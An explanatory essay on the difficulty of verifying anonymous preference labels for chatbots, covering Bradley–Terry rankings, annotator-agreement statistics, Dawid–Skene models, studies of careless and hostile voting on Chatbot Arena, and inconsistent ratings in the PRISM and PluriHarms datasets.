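# Why anonymous preference feedback is hard to verify

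## What a preference label claims, and the checks that need a right answer

Chatbot developers often want to know which of two responses people like better, and for most requests they can only find out by asking. A person reads a prompt and two responses, then picks a response or calls a tie. The record of that choice is a preference label. The person who gives it is an annotator, who may be a contractor labeling thousands of pairs or a visitor to a public website, for whom "voter" is a more natural word. Developers use preference labels to rank models and to train new ones. This gives some people a reason for manipulation, which means giving labels to change a ranking or a trained model rather than to report a preference.

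In the 1970s, statisticians studying how doctors grade patients worked out how to audit human judgments without an answer key. Their method assumes that each item has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it, but many pairs of chatbot responses don't have one.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the public site of that name (later LMArena), where visitors compare two unnamed models and vote. One visitor pasted in a multiple-choice question from plant biology, asking for the term for a plant's change between its haploid form, with one set of chromosomes, and its diploid form, with two. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo replied with only the correct option, "an alternation of generations". Meta's Llama-2-13B-chat gave the same option and explained the two phases and why the other options were wrong. A student checking homework may want the bare answer, and a student revising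 for an exam may want the explanation. The paper lists the pair among its battles with no ground truth, since a reader could argue for either response, and no textbook can show that a vote for either one was a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a detailed answer one user prefers may strike another as too verbose.

### From votes to scores and training

By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. To turn the votes into a ranking, the site fits the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each model one score, s, and predicts the winner of a vote from the difference between two scores:

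P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If model A has a score of 1.0 and model B a score of 0, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the vote. A third model with a score of −0.5 would lose to A 82% of the time and to B 62% of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities, and Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero. To fit the scores, the software starts with the recorded votes and finds the scores that make them most probable. If A won 750 of 1,000 votes against B and there were no other votes, the best-fitting gap would be the logarithm of 750/250, or about 1.1. The formula has no term for the voter, so a vote counts the same whether the person read both responses or neither.

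*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents a preference label as a prompt, two candidate responses and a variable Z that records which one the annotator chose. A developer uses many of these records to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. This score serves as s in the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the annotators' choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model on the labelled pairs.

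Liu and colleagues remark that developers often treat these labels as a gold standard, a set of answers accepted as correct and used to mark other answers right or wrong. Although the labels serve as the gold standard for the model, there is none for the annotators.

### How auditors check ordinary labels

With a gold standard, checking is easy. The auditor mixes items with known answers into the work and counts the mistakes; a later section takes up what becomes of these planted questions when the task is preference. Without one, the usual recourse is inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. Raw agreement flatters annotators because some of it comes from luck, so researchers commonly report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

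kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who each choose the left-hand response half the time would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Values well below that are common when a task leaves room for interpretation. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites kappas of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, and 0.46 for HateXplain, which labels hate speech.

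A recent study of Reddit used agreement between workers to check the quality of their labels. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) classified posts and comments on a Brexit forum as for Brexit, against it or neither. Eight workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each text, and the researchers kept the majority label. They measured agreement as the share of labels that matched the majority. It reached 0.798 in test batches but was only 0.746 and 0.710 in the first two production batches. The researchers investigated and found that a few prolific workers were labelling texts without reading them, either at random or by a fixed rule. Like all the workers in the study, these workers had completed at least 1,000 tasks and had approval rates of 98% or more. Their rates were high despite such behaviour because people who post tasks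 on the marketplace are often reluctant to reject work.

Rizoiu and colleagues then calculated how often each worker's labels matched the majority of the other annotators on the same texts. They flagged anyone below 25% as malicious and had the affected texts labelled again. Agreement in the two batches rose to 0.87 and 0.91. For later batches they admitted only workers who had matched the majority at least half the time over 20 or more labels. Last, they discarded texts on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed, reasoning that such splits come from ambiguous writing rather than bad workers. Discarding these texts raised overall agreement from 0.740 to 0.804.

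The jump in agreement in the two bad batches suggests that the right workers were replaced, but part of it is automatic, because replacing workers who disagree with the majority raises agreement whatever their reasons. The 25% threshold is also lenient. A worker who guesses among three labels will match the majority a third of the time on average, and one who always answers "neither" would match it on the 78% of texts in the finished dataset that carry that label. "Malicious" is also a strong word for people saving effort, which is what the paper describes. Still, the method has a sound basis, because for most of these texts there was a right answer about whether they expressed a view on Brexit, and a worker who hadn't read them couldn't know it.

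Counting matches with the majority treats all annotators as equally good judges of one another. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to avoid this. Their data came from anaesthetists who had graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, working from a standard form. Nobody had the correct grades. The Dawid–Skene model supposes that each patient has one true grade, which no one observes, and that each rater has a table of error rates: the chance of answering 1, 2, 3 or 4 when the true grade is 1, the same again when it is 2, and so on. The probability of all the labels on a single item is then

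P(labels on the item) = Σ_k π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, label from rater j)

Here π_k is the share of items whose true class is k, and θ_j(k, label) is the entry in rater j's table for that true class and that answer. The algorithm estimates these values iteratively. It starts with a guess at the true classes, such as each item's majority label, and tabulates each rater's errors against that guess. It then revises the guess by giving more weight to raters with few errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

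The method can do better than a majority vote. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the anaesthetists' data and found almost no remaining doubt about the grade of 40 of the 45 patients. They also fitted the model to the ratings of five dentists who had checked X-rays of teeth for decay. On 789 teeth only the fifth dentist reported decay, and a majority rule would mark every one of those reports as an error. Under the fitted model, many of them are false alarms, since it estimates that this dentist reports decay in 31% of healthy teeth. But it also estimates that the fifth dentist catches 91% of decayed teeth, while the other four catch between 41% and 71%.

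### Unknown truth and absent truth

The model needs two assumptions to produce these results. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies independence as the key one, meaning that once the true class is given, one annotator's answer carries no further information about another's. People who share a taste or coordinate break this assumption. The other assumption is that each item has exactly one correct class, which is so natural for teeth that it is easy to miss. Pullin and colleagues qualify it, writing that the goal is to estimate the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined".

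The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has a true class. A tooth has one. The dentist doesn't know it while looking at the X-ray, but examining the tooth itself could reveal it. In the plant-biology example, both responses name the right term, and which is better depends on who is asking, so there is no true class for further examination to reveal. The model cannot distinguish the two cases because it produces a class for every item.

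Suppose three annotators, Ruth, Omar and Inge, compare pairs in which both responses are correct and one is longer. Ruth and Omar like long answers, Inge likes short ones, and each follows their own taste on 95% of the pairs and slips on the rest. The long response is randomly placed on the left or right. When fitted to enough of these labels, the model will identify the side with the long response as "correct" and estimate error rates of 5% for Ruth and Omar and 95% for Inge. These estimates describe the data perfectly, so no test of statistical fit will reveal a problem.

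The labels fit equally well with a solution in which the short response is always correct, Inge errs 5% of the time and the other two raters err 95% of the time. The choice between the two solutions therefore rests on an assumption that raters are mostly right, which is reasonable for dentists. Pullin and colleagues build this assumption into their software as a starting belief that a rater picks the correct class 60% of the time. Because two of the three raters usually pick the longer response, the assumption leads to the solution in which the longer response is correct.

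The problem gets worse when the model uses its estimates to judge which response is correct. If Ruth and Omar both choose the left-hand response, each vote multiplies the odds that left is correct by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which makes the odds 361 to 1. If Inge then votes for the right, her honest vote counts as evidence for the left, because the model estimates that she is nearly always wrong. It multiplies the odds on the left by another 19, to 6,859 to 1. The rule from the Reddit study would flag her as malicious, because she matches Ruth and Omar on about 5% of the pairs where they agree, far below the 25% threshold. If another annotator who prefers short answers replaced Omar, the model would rate Inge as reliable and give Ruth the 95% error rate, even though Ruth hadn't changed any of her votes.

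Real tastes are less tidy than this, and a researcher who suspects that annotators fall into two groups can look for them. *Beyond Majority Voting* clusters annotators by how much they agree with one another and models each group separately, which would put Inge in a group with people who share her taste, if there were enough of them. Clustering could also group accounts that vote to a plan, since they agree with one another too, but they would look like just another group with a shared taste.

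Researchers who study disagreement itself face the same difficulty. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises work tracing disagreement to ambiguous wording, personal interpretation and differing values, and argues that the way developers pool labels for RLHF determines which interpretations survive. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) examines datasets in which people judge how good an argument is, and leaves open how much of the variation is error and how much is legitimate difference of opinion. Chiang and colleagues asked experts to fact-check responses, and even the experts disagreed with each other on 10% to 20% of pairs. The paper attributes this mostly to some prompts having no correct answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the established quality checks do not carry over to preference labels.

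### Three things a label could be right about

A preference label might still mean that one response is better for everyone. Sometimes that is a matter of fact, as when one program runs and the other crashes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built two test sets. For the first, they took 2,555 prompts from benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other subjects, collected 32 responses to each, and marked every response with an automatic check, such as a unit test, that anyone who doubts a mark can rerun. The second consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users, for which there is no such check.

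A label might instead record what this particular person prefers. That is a fact about the person, at least when they have a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often don't. But the auditor sees only the label, which is the same whether someone likes the short answer or was paid to vote for it.

A label might instead count as one draw from a population, which is how Liu and colleagues set up their mathematics. The fact to be established is then the share of a defined group that prefers one response to the other. Frick and colleagues take a similar view, calling the combined votes ground truth and relying on large numbers to smooth out individual noise. If 70% of the group prefers the long response, three in ten honest people will choose the short one, so a vote for it isn't evidence of dishonesty. A single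 honest label rules out only a share of 0% or 100%, depending on which response it favors. With a hundred honest labels from randomly chosen members of the group, the share favoring the long response would usually be within nine percentage points of the true share.

That holds only if the voters are both honest and randomly chosen. Visitors to Chatbot Arena select themselves, and Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, so it is unclear whose preferences the total represents. Honesty is also hard to check. Suppose a tenth of the labels come from people who always vote for the short response. The observed share for the long one drops from 70% to 63%, the same result that an honest population split 63 to 37 would produce. Collecting more votes in the same way would only make the auditor more confident in the 63% figure.

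### Three meanings of "anonymous"

Chatbot Arena calls its battles anonymous because the voter does not learn the models' names until after voting. It also filters out conversations in which the name of a model or company appears. These precautions are meant to keep brand loyalty from influencing the vote, and they do not affect whether anyone can verify the voter.

Another kind of anonymity arises when a company publishes its labels without the annotators' identities, which the company itself may still know. If each row keeps a stable code for its annotator, outsiders can group one annotator's labels and calculate agreement rates like those in the Reddit study. They can't do this if the company releases only majority labels or totals, which is one reason *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* calls the release of individual labels crucial.

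Voters are hardest to audit when the platform does not know who they are. Chatbot Arena is free and open to everyone, so when Chiang and colleagues searched for abnormal voters, they had to rely on IP addresses, which identify internet connections rather than people. Each voter also provides little data. According to a table in the Chatbot Arena paper, the platform's 90,051 users account for 243,329 conversations, fewer than three each, while 143 people account for the 338,704 conversations in Anthropic's published preference data, roughly 2,400 each. Dawid and Skene's anaesthetists all graded the same 45 patients, but Chatbot Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so a pair of responses ordinarily receives one vote, from the person who asked the question, and there is no second annotator's vote to compare it with.

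## Sincere, careless and hostile votes that look alike: a 2024 study of Chatbot Arena

An auditor who doubts a Chatbot Arena vote has no second vote to compare it with, and little to go on beyond the prompt, the two responses and the choice. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, asked how much bad votes could distort the site's ranking and whether anyone could identify them afterwards. They describe three sources of trouble. Apathetic voters come for the free chatbots and have no reason to vote carefully. Adversarial voters want to push a particular model up the ranking. Arbitrary votes come from people who do their best to choose when a reasonable person could prefer either response.

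Zhao and colleagues call careless votes "apathetic" and hostile votes "adversarial". An "arbitrary" vote is a sincere vote on a pair with no clear winner, and they don't want such votes thrown out. If two models do equally well on most everyday requests, a ranking ought to show it.

### Changing a tenth of the votes

The study used about 55,000 votes on 64 models, the largest set the site had released, and followed three of the models: two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and one model from the French company Mistral. The researchers replaced a share of the labels, recalculated the ranking and recorded where the three models placed. The new labels were random in one experiment, to imitate careless voters, and favored the model under test in the other, to imitate hostile voters.

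| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random | 1% hostile | 5% hostile | 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 | 36 | 32 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 | 34 | 34 | 29 |

With 10% random labels, one of the three models rose five places and another fell five. With 10% hostile labels, all three rose. The reported rises are four, nine and seven places, but the nine appears to be an error, since the printed ranks for Llama-2-13b-chat, 39 and 28, are eleven apart.

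Careless and hostile votes do different kinds of damage. If a model wins 40% of its battles and a tenth of its votes become coin flips, its win rate rises to 41%. The win rates of similarly ranked models also drift towards 50%, so the order should mostly survive. If a tenth of its votes instead become votes for the model, its win rate rises to 46%, while those of similarly ranked models barely change.

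The five-place moves under random voting owe a lot to chance. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random labels but rose five with 10%. In the hostile experiment, Llama-2-7b-chat dropped two places when 1% of the votes were hostile votes in its favor. The three models together appear in fewer than 10% of the votes, so each has at most about 1,800 on average. On a rough calculation, a win rate based on 1,800 votes has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, and replacing a tenth of those votes at random typically adds half a percentage point of noise. The models in the middle of the table were so close together that their ranks were uncertain even with the original labels. By October 2024 the site had collected more than two million votes. More votes would shrink these chance movements if careless voters spread themselves evenly over the models, but would not reduce the effect of hostile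 votes if their share stayed the same.

Both experiments treat the released votes as true preferences, but those votes already include whatever careless and hostile voting got past the site's filters. The experiments therefore measure how far the ranking moves when vote quality gets worse, not how far off the original ranking already was. The 10% is also an assumption. Zhao and colleagues knew of no study of how ordinary visitors behave on such sites, and wrote that they had no way to estimate the careless share. They did check that automated voting was feasible. In October 2024 they used a program to vote on the live site, choosing only ties to avoid favoring any model, and the bot detection did not stop them.

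Figures from Chiang and colleagues allow only a poor guess at the share of careless votes. In a sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b-chat, users favored GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time. Two graduate students who fact-checked the same responses favored it 89.4% and 86.9% of the time. If attentive users would have voted like these two, random votes making up about 18% of the total would explain the gap. But Chiang and colleagues attribute the users' lower agreement with the experts mostly to mistakes and overlooked factual errors, and sincere voters can miss errors too.

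Later work has confirmed that the rankings are fragile, but it also shows that this fragility is little evidence of whether the votes are honest. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and a language model used as a judge classed both choices as atypical. Few single votes would look more suspicious, but these could both be sincere, because among tens of thousands of sincere voters a few will prefer the weaker model's response.

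Huang and colleagues ran the same check on basketball results, where the winners are not in doubt, and found that dropping 17 of 109,892 games changes the top team. By contrast, they had to drop 92 of 3,355 human votes to change the leader on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert annotators. The rankings in these studies are long outdated, but any ranking with closely spaced leaders will be similarly sensitive to the removal of a few results.

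### Four careful students who disagreed

In the Reddit study, researchers caught careless workers by looking for those who rarely agreed with anyone else. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this method could work for open-ended questions, such as "How can the education system be improved?" They recruited four computer science undergraduates with a keen interest in language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students judged responses from four pairs of models on five criteria (thesis, organization, reasoning, perspectives and writing style), whereas Chatbot Arena gives voters no criteria.

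For four annotators, the paper uses Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to groups by counting how often any two members agree on an item. Zero means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often. For comparison, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.428.

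The students did much worse. The table in Zhao and colleagues lists 20 kappas from −12.15 to 27.16. Kappa cannot exceed 1, so these must have been multiplied by 100, much as *Beyond Majority Voting* writes kappas as percentages. Divided by 100, they range from −0.12 to 0.27 and average about 0.06, with 13 of the 20 within 0.1 of zero. Even for comparisons of GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5, the highest value was 0.20.

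Filtering by agreement stops working when the kappa between careful annotators is as low as 0.06. With two equally common labels, that kappa means two careful annotators agree on 53% of items, while someone clicking at random would agree with either of them on 50%. An auditor comparing a suspect's labels with one other person's would need about 1,100 shared items for that gap of three percentage points to reach two standard errors. At the 71.4% agreement of the research-report experts, 22 items would be enough, but two Chatbot Arena voters rarely have even one in common.

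The study is very small, though, with four annotators from one field, and the paper does not give the number of prompts or any margin of error for the kappas. Such gaps are common. *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a review that included a full manual reading of 284 papers, found that researchers often under-report how they design human evaluations. Agreement on open-ended writing also need not be close to zero. The research-report experts had a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts, so agreement may depend heavily on the topic and on who is judging.

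Kappa can also be low when people agree. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts gave the same label 92.6% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.067, because nearly all the labels were "correct" and chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. The students' table contains only kappas, so the students may have mostly favored the same model in some pairs.

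The same correction weakens some evidence in Chatbot Arena's favor. Chiang and colleagues report that users and experts agreed on 72.8% to 83.1% of battles and take this as a sign of decent votes. The lowest figure, 72.8%, comes from the comparison with Llama-2-13b-chat, where users favored GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and one expert favored it 89.4% of the time. Ignoring ties, two people who voted at those rates without reading anything would agree on about 75% of battles. The highest figure, 83.1%, is stronger evidence because chance agreement in that comparison would be about 71%.

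Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested agreement filters on data in which other quality checks had already identified the spammers, meaning people who gave low-quality answers, but their answers had been kept. They considered 22 datasets and found two that qualified. In one, 123 people, including 19 known spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. The other is a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. Everyone answered every question, so the filters had far more overlapping answers to compare than Chatbot Arena could provide.

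The researchers scored each annotator by average Cohen's kappa with the others and by two more elaborate methods, then removed the lowest scorers. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, the kappa filter helped only when it removed fewer than 10% of annotators. Removing more than about 5% generally moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators, because the filters were discarding people with minority opinions. Most spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which an agreement filter can easily miss.

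### One total, several explanations

Suppose models A and B receive 1,000 votes, of which 850 are sincere, 100 are careless and 50 are hostile. The sincere votes favor A by 70% to 30%, the careless votes split evenly, and the hostile votes all go to B. Model A receives 595 sincere votes and 50 careless ones, for a total of 645. Model B receives 255 sincere, 50 careless and 50 hostile votes, for a total of 355. About 72% of B's votes are therefore sincere, and an auditor who threw them all out would lose about five sincere votes for every hostile one removed.

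Working out that 72% requires knowing the mixture, and all the auditor sees is 645 votes against 355. In general,

share of votes for A = s × p + c / 2

where s is the share of voters who are sincere, p is the share of sincere voters who prefer A, and c is the careless share. The remaining voters are hostile to A and add nothing to its total. The auditor has one number on the left and three unknowns on the right. If everyone is sincere and 64.5% prefer A, the total is the same. It is also the same if 70% of sincere voters prefer A, 27.5% of voters are careless and nobody is hostile. If the hostile voters are working for A instead, sincere support could be as low as 60%, with hostile votes making up about 11% of the total. The Bradley–Terry model would put A ahead of B by 0.60 in all of these cases, although the gap among the original sincere voters is 0.85.

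Researchers have run into this problem outside preference data. In *What is the ground truth?* (2021), people who tagged the sounds in audio recordings agreed only moderately. Simulated annotators who tagged at random showed almost no agreement, which suggested that the real annotators were mostly paying attention and hearing different things. The paper draws no definite conclusion, because its data could not separate inattention from differences in perception.

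In principle, extra observations can separate the explanations. Suppose the site shows all 1,000 voters the same pair a second time. If sincere voters have settled preferences and hostile voters stick to their plan, only careless voters change their answers, and they do so half the time. Fifty answers change, so the auditor can infer that 100 voters are careless. Next, the site shows everyone a planted pair in which B's response is plainly wrong. B gets 100 votes. Half of the careless voters account for 50 of them, so the other 50 must come from hostile voters. The auditor can then put both shares into the formula and recover the 70%.

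Each step depends on people behaving as assumed. Sincere people sometimes change their minds, which would make them look careless. If hostile voters recognize the planted question and answer it correctly, the hostile share appears to be zero and the estimate of sincere support for A comes out at 66%. Even if everything works, the people who fail the planted question are as likely to be careless as hostile.

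It also helps to know something about the annotators. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) built a statistical model that gives each item a separate correct label for each group of annotators, so that a minority's shared view doesn't count as error. They tested it on 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five labels for each of 500 items. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for a comparable method that allows only one correct label per item. But the simulated spammers answered at random rather than following a plan. The model also requires each annotator's group as input, which an anonymous site could get only by asking visitors or by inferring it from their votes.

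### Comparing rankings and asking for reasons

Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing users' overall rankings of the models. People who disagree about particular responses may still agree on which models are better, so a user whose ranking is unlike anyone else's might be voting carelessly. They did not test the idea, but later research on Chatbot Arena's users shows how well it might work.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated individual rankings from an earlier release of the site's votes. Only 115 of its 13,383 users, fewer than 1%, had cast the 25 votes the method required. For those 115, the researchers measured how well each person's ranking matched the overall one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts scores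 a little after each result.

Some of this is probably noise, although Gârbacea and colleagues see it as strong evidence that people want different things from chatbots. These users asked an average of 59 questions each, spread over as many as 20 models, so many models would have had only a few battles. Bradley–Terry scores are unreliable with so few battles, because if a model wins its only battle, its best-fitting score is infinitely high. Elo ratings avoid this problem because they move in small steps, which may explain much of the difference between 0.04 and 0.43.

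Neither figure works as a filter. A careless voter's ranking should have a correlation of about zero with the overall one, and a typical active user's correlation is barely higher by the Bradley–Terry measure. Even with Elo ratings, only 43% of these users had a correlation that was statistically distinguishable from zero, so a filter that required one would discard more than half of the site's most active voters. The filter would work even less well against a hostile voter who cares about a single model, because the rest of that voter's ranking can be ordinary. Statistical tests can check a user's voting history for other anomalies, but they also require users who vote often.

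The other proposal is to ask voters for written reasons. Zhao and colleagues expect this to make careless voters think harder or skip the vote, and to help auditors filter out careless and hostile votes. Ivey and colleagues describe some precedent for this, in which researchers collected annotators' explanations for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and evaluated them to separate errors from valid disagreement.

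A reason gives the auditor more to check. If someone writes that the left-hand response gets a date wrong, the auditor can look it up. If the reason describes something that appears in neither response, the voter probably didn't read them. A reason based on taste gives the auditor much less to check. In the plant-biology example, a student might write "I only wanted the term, and this one is shorter." The auditor can see that the response is shorter, but whether the student wanted only the term is as hard to check as the vote was. A person paid to favor that response could write the same sentence, or have a chatbot write it.

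Asking for reasons also burdens users, as Zhao and colleagues warn, and visitors who came to try a free chatbot may stop voting if they have to explain themselves. The remaining voters could be more careful, but they could also be less representative, and people with a stake in the result have more motive than most to write explanations.

Huang and colleagues recommend a lighter version, in which voters state how confident they are and the ranking gives confident votes more weight. That would reduce the influence of sincere voters who could hardly choose between two responses and of careless voters who admit to guessing, but a hostile voter could claim complete confidence every time.

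## The same person asked twice: unstable ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Showing voters the same pair twice separates careless voters from sincere ones only if sincere voters answer the same way both times. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people change their answers when asked the same question again. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is also true of the people whose judgments are used to train chatbots, and that some of their labels reflect no preference at all.

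### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, giving what survey researchers call non-attitudes. People do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically.

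The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem in 1995. People often have no ready-made ranking of their options, so when asked, they build one from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference may be real at the time, but different wording can change it. For example, people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" rather than "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

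Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four categories. A non-attitude carries no information about what the person values. A constructed preference carries some, because it reflects the considerations that mattered to the person at that moment. A measurement artifact occurs when the task fails, for example because someone misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the response. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across wordings, and predicts the person's choices elsewhere.

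In the paper's notation, an annotator's preference on item x is 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means no preference. The auditor sees only r(x, c), the answer given under conditions c, which include the timing, the wording and the order of the responses. A single answer can't reveal ∅, because the annotator has to choose a response even without a preference. The auditor can check for ∅ by asking about the same x under different conditions. Someone with a preference should usually give the same answer a week later, or when the responses are swapped.

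### Two sets of ratings

Few datasets contain the repeated items that this test needs, so the researchers used PRISM and PluriHarms. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people who talked with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings from 100 people who judged the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

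Ghafouri and colleagues used a text-embedding model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

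Both figures include people who were responding to real differences. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 have identical prompts, but only 65 of those also have identical responses. In the other 70, the annotator may have thought one response was better than the other.

The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. For example, one prompt asks what personal details a school records about its pupils, while its partner asks only how the school records and shares grades. About half of the annotators rated the broader request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected, yet their ratings are included in the 35.7% of comparisons counted as inconsistent. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent comparisons are of this kind.

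The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged each to be the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of those 281 comparisons, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version. But 89% of annotators scored two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives within 15 points of each other.

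An appendix reports a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. The rate stays between 54% and 55% as the required similarity rises from 0.60 to an exact match. If the rate measured how often people contradict themselves, it should fall as the items become more alike. PRISM's participants scored several responses to each prompt, so a search that matches only prompts would mostly find people who liked one response more than another, which is what Kirk and colleagues asked them to report. The paper's claim that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs is probably based on this larger pool.

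### Forty-four identical exchanges

To rule out such differences, the researchers narrowed the 136 pairs to those with the same annotator, prompt, response and model. They sorted the remaining 44 cases, whose ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, into the four categories.

| Category | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
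| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 |

In the "Hello" case, the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and one person rated that exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would produce those ratings. They called the Kanye West ratings a constructed preference because a reader could see the answer as balanced or evasive, depending on what came to mind.

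The 57% is a share of the contradictions, not of all ratings. The researchers selected these cases because the scores conflicted, and they acknowledge that the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among consistent responses. For example, a person with no opinion could rate a greeting 50 every time and never appear in the table.

The sorting depends on judgment. The coding was based on five features of each case, including the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks were. The paper takes this split as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but the coding rules nearly guarantee it because they treat greetings as content people have no preferences about.

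Other explanations fit the "Hello" scores too. A rating of 100 could mean that nothing was wrong with the greeting, 50 that there was nothing to judge, and 10 that it was no use to anyone, which would make the differences a problem with the scale. In some of the 44 cases, no time may have passed between the ratings. After the opening turn in PRISM, participants rated two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same short greeting twice. Someone shown two identical responses might rate them differently because the task seemed to call for it.

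### What removing inconsistent annotators changed

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random set of that annotator's ratings

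A ratio near 1 means an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most annotators averaged below 1, so their ratings were more consistent than chance. Those with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers conclude that less stable annotators tend to rate more leniently.

This measure can count careful reading as inconsistency. Suppose five prompts mention self-harm, ranging from a question about keeping a relative safe to a request for dangerous instructions. One annotator reacts to the subject and rates them 85, 90, 88, 92 and 90. Another judges each request separately and rates them 20, 45, 60, 80 and 95. The second annotator's scores vary far more and have a lower average, 60 against 89, although neither annotator has contradicted themselves. Li and colleagues deliberately built this kind of variety into PluriHarms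 by generating prompts at 11 levels of harm. Careful reading could therefore explain at least part of the link between "inconsistency" and leniency.

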